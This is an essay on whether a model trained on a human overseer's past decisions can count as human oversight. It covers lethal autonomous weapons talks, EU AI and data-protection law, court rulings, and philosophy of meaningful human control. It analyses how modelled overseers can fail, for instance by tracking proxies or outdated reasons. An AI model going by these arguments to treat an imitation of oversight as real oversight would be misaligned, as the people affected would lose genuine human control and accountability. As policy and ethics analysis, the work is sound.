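Delegates also disagreed about when the human must be able to act. One proposal was that humans should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh's delegate, by contrast, said that the draft's wording, which allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", must not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

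### What the experts adopted on 4 September

Paragraph 25 of the report that the group adopted by consensus describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able to find, choose and attack a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, who quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the new wording covers much looser networks of sensors, software and weapons.

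The report uses the phrase "control and human judgment" for the human role. A week later, in den Bosch presented the result in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and described this as a requirement meant to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The report also lists measures for putting the requirement into practice. Italy's delegate confirmed that humans may exercise the control directly or indirectly. Mexico's delegate regretted that the text does not define human judgment and control more clearly.

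To reach agreement, states dropped several requirements that would have been hard for a modelled overseer to meet. The July draft had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Brazil and Cuba complained afterwards that the adopted text lacks such references. Under the July wording, the commander's army might have had to explain why the model approved the truck, and a log of yes-or-no answers would not have helped much. France said the text also still lacked limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute.

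Turkey had reservations about even this weaker text. A few hours before the adoption, it stated that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. If other governments share that reading, much of what the commander's model does could be allowed.

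### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations, and the decision about a treaty belonged to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) described the plan in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, and took the backing of 163 countries for a UN resolution on 29 October as a sign of wide political support for controls.

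Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

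Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout a week of talks on autonomous weapons and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, wrote that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted such rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

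Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028, but the decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting, while Swissinfo called the result a minimal consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes both accounts. They are compatible because the group may now draft an instrument, but no government has promised to comply with it.

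### Where the main parties stand

The Red Cross wants a treaty, but its idea of control is less demanding than campaigners' slogans might suggest. In the September debate its delegate said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The organisation would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change status, and its August paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use by the time of the strike.

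Either limit would decide the commander's case without anyone having to assess her model, because her drones kill people and a truck is a military target only while somebody is using it as one. In December, the ICRC's blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which renewed the argument for a ban.

Stop Killer Robots comes closest to explicitly ruling out oversight by a model of a human. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, it responded to the draft's reference to a chain of human command and control by emphasising that such chains "will and must always be human". It also holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. A chain in which another piece of software connects the targeting software to the trigger would not meet that standard, no matter whose decisions that software imitates.

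The United States praised the September report for explaining how control and human judgement relate to each other, and wants several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply existing law. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, then said that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Under that position, Russia could declare that oversight by a model of a commander is one of its methods, and other governments would have no agreed definition to cite against it.

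China said little in September beyond asking for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a working paper it gave the expert group in 2022, it called some autonomous weapons "unacceptable" and listed their basic characteristics: they are lethal, act without human intervention or control through the whole process, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, the commander's drones would not count if somebody could call them back.

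After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported the remark, but no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither account defined involvement or control.

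### Whether the drones act "without intervention"

None of the drafts and statements quoted here mentions a weapon that gets its approvals from a model of its commander. Applying them to such a weapon is therefore an inference that governments could reject.

Paragraph 25 is the easiest to apply. It counts intervention only by a human "operating the system", and the commander, busy with other work, isn't operating it. The December draft more explicitly referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging the target. The commander's decisions in the log came months or years before anyone saw this truck. Directive 3000.09 supports the same conclusion, since it classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a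 person, so a model can't fill that role.

Her army might reply that the model is an independent check on the weapon, like the inspector on Manheim and Homewood's factory line. The adopted wording leaves little room for this argument, because the drone, the targeting software and the approving model are technological components operating together with a weapon, even if the model runs on a server in another country. The older phrase, "functionally integrated", would have given the army a slightly stronger argument. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which can fire without the data. But these drones cannot fire without an approval, so the model would probably have counted as part of the weapon under the old wording.

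A better argument for the army is that the commander has already chosen the targets through the kinds of strike she approved. In den Bosch addressed a similar argument on the day of the adoption. Under the United Nations record of his understanding, a weapon's users may themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they only set a category, and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The model has learned a category of acceptable strikes from the log, and that category is unusually vague because nobody has written down its boundaries.

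Whether paragraph 25 applies also depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If the commander still approves every strike by day and the army switches the model on at night, the drones can attack without her, so they appear to fall under the paragraph during the day as well.

This only determines what kind of weapon she has. The report does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons in general, but it applies its requirements to them, including the one about human judgement.

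### Whether training the model can be her judgement

Israel's position is the most helpful to the army. Its delegate said that people might exercise human judgement through a system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Training a model on a commander's decisions is a form of design. Canada's delegate similarly said that humans could take the necessary actions before an attack as well as during it, including through indirect control. If design alone were enough, the commander's two years of approvals would give the army a stronger claim to human judgement than can be made for most weapons, because engineers seldom base a weapon's settings on so many considered decisions about real strikes.

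But Canada also wanted a human to determine how much control the situation requires, and the Red Cross ties control to the circumstances of a specific attack. The log has no information about the circumstances of tonight's attack. Britain's delegate pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate. The commander made these judgements about the strikes in her log, but when she approved a strike two winters ago, she did not consider the harm or advantage of striking tonight's truck, which had not yet been loaded.

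Much then depends on how much counts as one "attack". Suppose an officer launches six drones to patrol four kilometres of road for three hours, with a limit of five strikes. She has checked that no civilian convoy is due, knows from tests how often the model makes mistakes on similar roads, and has judged the expected effects of the whole patrol. A lawyer who treats the patrol as one attack could say that a human decided on it. But if each strike is a separate attack, no human decided on any of them. The positions described above don't settle which view is right, and lawyers disagree about it for ordinary weapons too.

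In this example, the launching officer's judgement is the one that might satisfy the law. Whether the model imitates the commander, another officer or nobody makes no difference, provided the launching officer knows what it will allow. None of these texts gives special weight to a model's likeness to a trusted person, which DARPA's programme measures as a basis for delegation. That likeness could still help the launching officer if she knows the commander well enough to foresee what a good imitation of the commander would approve.

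Suppose the army also removes the launching officer. Sensors along the road launch the drones whenever they detect an engine after dark, and the model decides the rest. The old log is then the only human judgement left about targets. This arrangement might still satisfy Israel's wording, because people designed the system and chose to switch it on. It would not satisfy the Red Cross's wording. It would also fail the December draft's requirement for a legal assessment by a human, unless somebody made that assessment when the army first activated the sensors and it could still hold for every night that followed.

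The American phrase is harder to interpret. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement, and the officer who launches the patrol can at least do that. If sensors control the patrol instead, a US lawyer would have to argue that somebody's decision when the system went live was an appropriate level of judgement for killing people on a road. The flexible wording doesn't rule out that argument, but a senior Pentagon reviewer would probably be uncomfortable with it.

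### What the human is supposed to do there

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, offer a way to test whether these formulas serve their purpose. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they give the human three roles. As a failsafe, the human keeps a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. As the bearer of accountability, the human is someone a court can hold responsible. As a moral agent, the human ensures that nothing without moral agency makes decisions over life and death.

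A model could serve partly as a failsafe, and would do so best if it failed in different cases from the targeting software. If both systems mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a mortar in the same grainy video, the model's approval adds no protection, though a tired commander might make the same mistake. The model can't bear accountability, as delegations agreed in the 2019 principles. This creates a danger of harm for which nobody can fairly answer, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The model also isn't a moral agent on any ordinary view, however often its answers match those of one.

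Amoroso and Tamburrini also rank degrees of human control, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. One level down, software proposes targets and a human chooses among them. On the lower three levels, software selects the target, and a human approves it (in the loop), has a short time to veto it (on the loop), or has no part in the decision (out of the loop). They would make the top two levels the default and have states agree on exceptions. The commander originally approved targets that software had picked, which was already below their default. Replacing her with the model puts the drones at the bottom of the scale, even though targets still need approval.

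For a related reason, Davidovic is sceptical of demands for a human in the loop. In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), she argued that people who call for such control often fail to identify what they want it for, and that different purposes need different institutions. An army that wants fewer mistakes might do better to have its officers test the software than approve strikes one by one, but more testing will not make anyone answerable for each death.

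The September report does say what human judgement is for: compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Delegations that wanted more, including Panama and Cuba, complained that ethical considerations had disappeared from the text. That omission strengthens the case for the commander's model. If human judgement is there to keep attacks lawful, an army can at least try to show with test results that the model helps. If the text had kept a moral requirement that a person make the decision to kill, test results would have been irrelevant to that requirement.

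## What statutes and courts require of a human decision-maker

Civilian law is more explicit than the weapons talks about who must do the overseeing. The EU's AI Act and its data protection law both refer to people, and courts have ruled on what an employee or official must do before a decision counts as human. The AI Act exempts military systems, so it doesn't apply to the commander, but civilians can hold similar roles.

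An AI system finds people whom the state may have overpaid and proposes reclaiming the money. For three years, no demand was sent until a benefits officer had read the file and agreed, and she often refused when repayment would have caused hardship. Engineers then trained a model on her decisions, and that model now approves or rejects each demand.

### Natural persons under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. A natural person is a human being, so the model doesn't qualify. The officer does, but her old decisions do little to help the office meet this requirement, because she made them before the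 system was in use.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to reverse an output or stop the system, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at each decision. The benefits office could put the officer on the loop, letting the model handle every case while she monitors the results, cancels demands she disagrees with and halts the system if it goes wrong. The article also lets providers build some oversight measures into the system, and a provider might present the model as one of them. The officer would still have to be able to oversee the model, since its approvals are part of what the high-risk system does.

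The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and models of people would not count. The Act drops this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can do great harm.

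As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, though the Commission may limit them for products that other EU law already covers equally well. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

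In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a forum that the Commission hosts, one commenter doubted that many organisations would have employees continuously supervise every AI-assisted decision. The commenter expected AI agents to record each opportunity to intervene and check whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. Such an agent could help prove that the officer had a real chance to stop a demand, but it couldn't take the officer's place.

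### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a demand for thousands of euros does. A decision is still solely automated when a model approves what another system proposed.

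In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The benefits office would probably need a law. Under any of the exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So the office may be able to use the model lawfully, but only as automated decision-making, with a human available on request.

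This resembles Christiano's counterfactual oversight, in which a human also reviews only a few of the machine's decisions. The main differences are that the affected person selects the case, instead of it being chosen at random, and that the review can change the outcome. But complaints are a poor measure of the model's errors, because people it wrongly lets keep the money have no reason to complain.

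The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the bank a score predicting whether she would repay. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice held that where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The applicant might then get no explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

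The benefits office therefore couldn't solve its problem just by having the officer sign whatever the model approves. With 400 files in a seven-hour day, she would have about a minute for each. If she almost always followed the model, a court could treat the model's output as the decision, even though the model had learned from her.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives the result of the case in its title, but the ruling doesn't cover every score. Article 22 becomes relevant when a score helps determine what happens to a particular person. A learned reward model that rates a chatbot's answers during training usually doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness or entitlement to benefits.

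### Human review that is only symbolic

European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new provided by a person who contests a decision. A more recent definition from the body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions (EDPS, 2025) requires at least one human operator to be actively involved in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, and able to intervene.

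The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard on 4 April 2023 in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's English summary, *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than a "purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, notes that this overturned the lower court's finding on this point.

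WageIndicator also reports that Ola's drivers had asked how the company used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", and how it allocated rides. The court upheld their appeal too. According to the EU agency Eurofound, Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty in October 2023 for not complying with the ruling against it.

Under these rulings, a careless human reviewer doesn't satisfy Article 22 any more than a modelled one does. This weakens the defence of modelled overseers on the grounds that people review machines carelessly, even if they do. An office that replaces a careless reviewer with a faithful model might make better decisions, but its legal position would be roughly the same, except that it could no longer claim that a human reviews them.

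The law is less clear about how good a real review has to be. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws specify too little about the quality of human oversight. A court can recognise a reviewer who does nothing, but it would find it harder to assess an officer who spends four minutes reading each file and agrees with the model 97% of the time. She may be deferring to the model, or the model may accurately predict what she would decide on her own.

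The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the country's version of Article 22, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act allows solely automated decisions much more widely than EU law does, but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to get a human to intervene.

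The Act lets a minister make regulations specifying cases in which meaningful human involvement is, or is not, "to be taken" to exist. A government could perhaps use this power to declare that an officer's regular audits of a model of her are enough. Regulations that counted the model alone as human involvement would be much harder to defend, but the question is partly political because a minister can decide what counts.

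### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a tax official had made any decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano spoke to both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest.

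Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in the letter and couldn't decide the matter again.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but they ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest and had not believed he had the authority to waive so much.

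The third judge, Kerr, thought that the majority had taken its test from an unsuitable case. That case concerned when a refugee tribunal member's conclusion became final, and nobody doubted that the member had reached one. Kerr would instead have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's mistaken version unread, it would have bound the tax office. Kerr also said that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

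If the majority's test applied to the benefits officer's model, its approvals would probably not be decisions, because the officer considered hundreds of other people's hardship but reached no conclusion about this person's. The majority accepted, however, that its general statement might not fit every issue, and a template letter nobody meant to send in that form is quite different from a system an agency deliberately puts in charge.

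Here, requiring a human mind protected the tax office rather than the citizen. The office could disown its own letter because nobody there had thought about what the letter said. An agency that used a model in place of its officer might be able to do the same whenever the model was too generous. Kerr's approach would hold the agency to what its machines send out. That is better for the person who relied on the letter, but it makes the agency answer for a decision that nobody had to think about, and doesn't turn the machine's output into human judgement.

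### Whether training a model is delegation

Parliament had given the Commissioner of Taxation the power to waive interest. The Commissioner delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Courts in common-law countries presume that officials must personally exercise the powers a statute gives them, and that a delegate may not delegate a power again (sub-delegation), unless the statute allows this expressly or by implication.

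Courts relax the presumption when the work would otherwise be impossible. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants can act in a minister's name, because no minister could take every decision personally. But in *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally. The order was therefore invalid, even if the junior minister decided exactly as the Secretary of State would have.

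Training a model on one's decisions is hard to describe as delegation. A delegate is normally a person or body that can hold an office and answer for how it uses the power, and a model can do neither. Even if a court treated the training as delegation, the benefits officer's own power was probably delegated to her, so she would need permission to sub-delegate it.

Instruction is a closer fit, since officials often give their staff guidelines for routine cases. But staff can read guidelines and a lawyer can challenge them, whereas the officer's log contains no stated rule. The House of Lords also held in *British Oxygen* (1971) that officials with a discretion must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Suppose a man explains that he spent the overpayment on his daughter's funeral, and the officer never had a case like it. Staff following guidelines can take the file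 to the officer, but the model will give an answer anyway unless its designers have arranged for it to refer such cases.

Without special legislation, training a model to apply an officer's standards is probably neither delegation nor instruction. The model is a tool, and the officer exercises her power only when she considers a case, with or without its help. When she leaves, her power passes to her successor because it belongs to the post, but the model continues to apply her standards.

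Legislatures can remove the difficulty by authorising computers to make decisions. As Kerr noted, Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. Australia's Migration Act treats certain computer decisions as the minister's if the minister has arranged for the program's use under ministerial control. Neither law requires the program to resemble an official. If Parliament authorises a machine to decide, a program that faithfully imitates the benefits officer has no better legal standing than one that applies a list of rules.

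### What organisations use the human for

Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), argues that these laws do more than protect people from machines. On Goldenfein's reading of the evidence, human oversight helps organisations manage compliance and efficiency and distribute accountability and liability, but it doesn't reliably improve how systems perform or bring them under human direction. The law can make the overseer a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input", and each role creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the system.

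The reviewer required by Article 22 seems to be a final decision-maker, and the person who oversees a high-risk system under Article 14 seems to be an operator. Raters who compare responses for a reward model might be a supply chain input, since a company buys their judgement to make its product and they have no say in how it uses the result.

If Goldenfein is right, a model could do much of the officer's work, such as processing files, but it couldn't take the blame for mistakes, which is what her employer needs from her. When the officer approved a cruel demand, her managers could discipline her and describe the mistake as hers. If a model replaced her, responsibility should move up to the managers who chose it, which might be better for the person who received the demand.

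The managers would have a reason to resist this. Because the model is based on the officer, they could call its decisions her own judgement, keep her name on the letters and treat her as the person who decided. Having seen a few hundred cases would then make her liable for thousands more that she never saw.

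## Whether moral responsibility reaches a human through a model of the overseer

Blaming the benefits officer for demands she never saw seems unfair, but absence alone doesn't excuse people. Someone who goes out and leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove is responsible for the fire that follows. Philosophers usually explain the difference by how much control the person had over the outcome, and some have tried to work out what control over a learning machine would involve.

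### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the usual view that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with a candle can blame the maker only if the candle did something unusual, such as explode. This division is fair because the manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and so control it.

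No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The operator didn't order this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

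Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects the remedy of having an expert check each output and answer for it, because a hospital that could supply the expert wouldn't need the program. The commander's army is in much the same position, because it trained the model so that she wouldn't have to look at each strike.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime. The more autonomous the weapon, the weaker the case for blaming its designers. An army could still blame the officer who ordered its use, but would then sometimes be blaming officers for actions "over which they had no control", and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that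 armies shouldn't use such weapons. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the passage about officers as the classic statement of the argument.

Using a model of an overseer adds the person it is based on to those who might be morally responsible. The commander may have less power over tonight's strike than any of the others, though she seems a likely candidate because the approvals follow her standards.

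Her model has an advantage over Matthias's lift, because the army can test exactly the model it will use if engineers finish training it before the army switches it on. But the model still has no manual, because nobody can read its standards off its internal settings, and Matthias points out that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't put into words. If the model keeps learning from her occasional answers, as in counterfactual oversight, it becomes more like the lift.

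### Guidance control

The best-known attempt to close the gap starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that someone can be responsible for an action even if her brain and upbringing caused it, as long as she has "guidance control" over it. Whether she has it depends on the process that led to the action, which they call its mechanism.

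The mechanism must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it must be able to recognise that reason and, in a wide enough range of circumstances, act on it. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and be unable to open the door. His phobia doesn't respond to the reason, so he isn't responsible for staying inside.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism is somebody else's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects.

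*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person knows the coin is random and chose to rely on it, so they can't blame the coin for the result. A commander who deliberately hands her approvals to a model might be in the same position. But if the engineers built the model from her log without asking her, she never chose to rely on it.

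Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from people to machines. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the mechanism can include drones and software as well as a brain. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

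### Whether the model responds to the commander's reasons

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan watches Federer win match point on television and concludes that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. The fan is right, but the channel was showing last year's final, in which Federer beat the same opponent. The fan has a true belief and good grounds for it, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year. Nozick says the fan doesn't know who won, because knowledge requires a belief that would have changed if the facts had been different.

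For a weapon, tracking the facts means that two conditional statements are true:

- If children were at the target, the system would register that children were there.
- If no children were there, it would not.

The system must also track people's moral reasons. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change with them.

A system can give the right answers for a long time without meeting these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so the program learned to look for snow. It did well on similar pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

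The model of the commander could go wrong in the same way. She refused strikes near the school on weekday mornings because children walk along that road. Suppose she judged 100 requests near the school, and a model using only the map and the clock agrees with her on 97. She refused the other three because children had come in on a Saturday for a sports day, but the model would have approved them. An engineer who tests the model on the log would be satisfied with it, though it would approve a strike at the next sports day. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. The engineer would need cases where the timetable wrongly predicts whether children are on the road, such as a school morning when the road is empty and a Saturday when it is full of children.

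If the model passes such tests, the tracking condition does not rule it out for being a model. The condition requires a system to respond to human moral reasons "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" separate a person from the effects. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* goes further and holds that people can control AI systems "by merely having those systems reliably aligned to their (moral) reasons", even if they do nothing at the time. This is close to the view that the commander's standards can control the drones while she does other work.

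Her reasons may change, however. Suppose she learns in spring that smugglers have started paying farm workers to drive at night, and decides that a truck on the road after dark is no longer good evidence of an enemy convoy. A model trained on last year's log will go on approving strikes as before. It does track the reasons she had last year, since it would have been a different model if she had thought this then. But the condition concerns the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, which now include what she has learned. She therefore gradually loses control of a frozen model as she learns. Regular retraining would limit this, as would the random consultations in counterfactual oversight.

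Tracking doesn't require the reasons to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under her control, which is why she is plainly guilty. A faithful model of a ruthless officer could meet the tracking condition for the same reason.

### Which reasons the model should follow

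Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, which a person acts on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against the action. If a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, that belief is part of her motivating reason. But if the day will be dry, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. A drug addict always acts on some motive, usually a strong one, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping, so Fischer and Ravizza would say that the addict lacks control. If the same standard applies to the commander's model, copying her mistakes makes the model more faithful to her but worse at tracking normative reasons.

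It can also be hard to say whose reasons the model tracks. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a strike would kill five farm workers, that counts against it whether the person deciding is the commander, an engineer or a general. So no set of reasons belongs to the commander in particular, and a model that responds to the right reasons responds to everyone's. Veluwenkamp concludes that if these theories are right, tracking can't show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible response is to let tracking govern how the system behaves and use only tracing to determine who is responsible.

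The point is convincing even without utilitarianism. A second officer who has never heard of the model might have refused exactly the same strikes as the commander. The model would then match both officers equally well, but nobody would hold the second one responsible for the strikes it approves. So if the commander is responsible, it must be because of something she did or knew, not because the model resembles her.

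Her reasons also differ in how far they extend beyond a single strike. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a car that turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, and also because she wants to get home and be rested for work. The intention to turn is a proximal reason, which is simple and close to the action. The plan for the evening is a distal reason, which is more remote and general.

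A system can respond to a person's proximal reasons without responding to their plans. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and its driver died. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons, but it wasn't responsive to his plan to arrive safely. Its designers could have made it slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored repeated warnings, but they didn't.

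A log of separate approvals leaves out distal reasons almost entirely. Suppose the model approves nine strikes in a week on the road to one village, each similar to strikes the commander approved. She might have stopped after three because she was trying to keep the villagers from joining the enemy and suspected that a fourth would drive them to it. A model that receives each request by itself cannot learn this. Engineers could also give it the week's history, but that would help only if the log contained enough weeks in which she held back.

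Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest a simple rule for conflicts: a system acts on a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it. Under this rule, a car may let its driver take the wheel, then take it back if she fails to slow down for an obstacle. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons often can't be ranked. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have good reasons for each without either being better or the two being exactly equal. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages may reasonably negotiate or punish. Kozlovski thinks that anyone who tried to settle such cases by giving every consideration a number and adding them up would be inventing the numbers.

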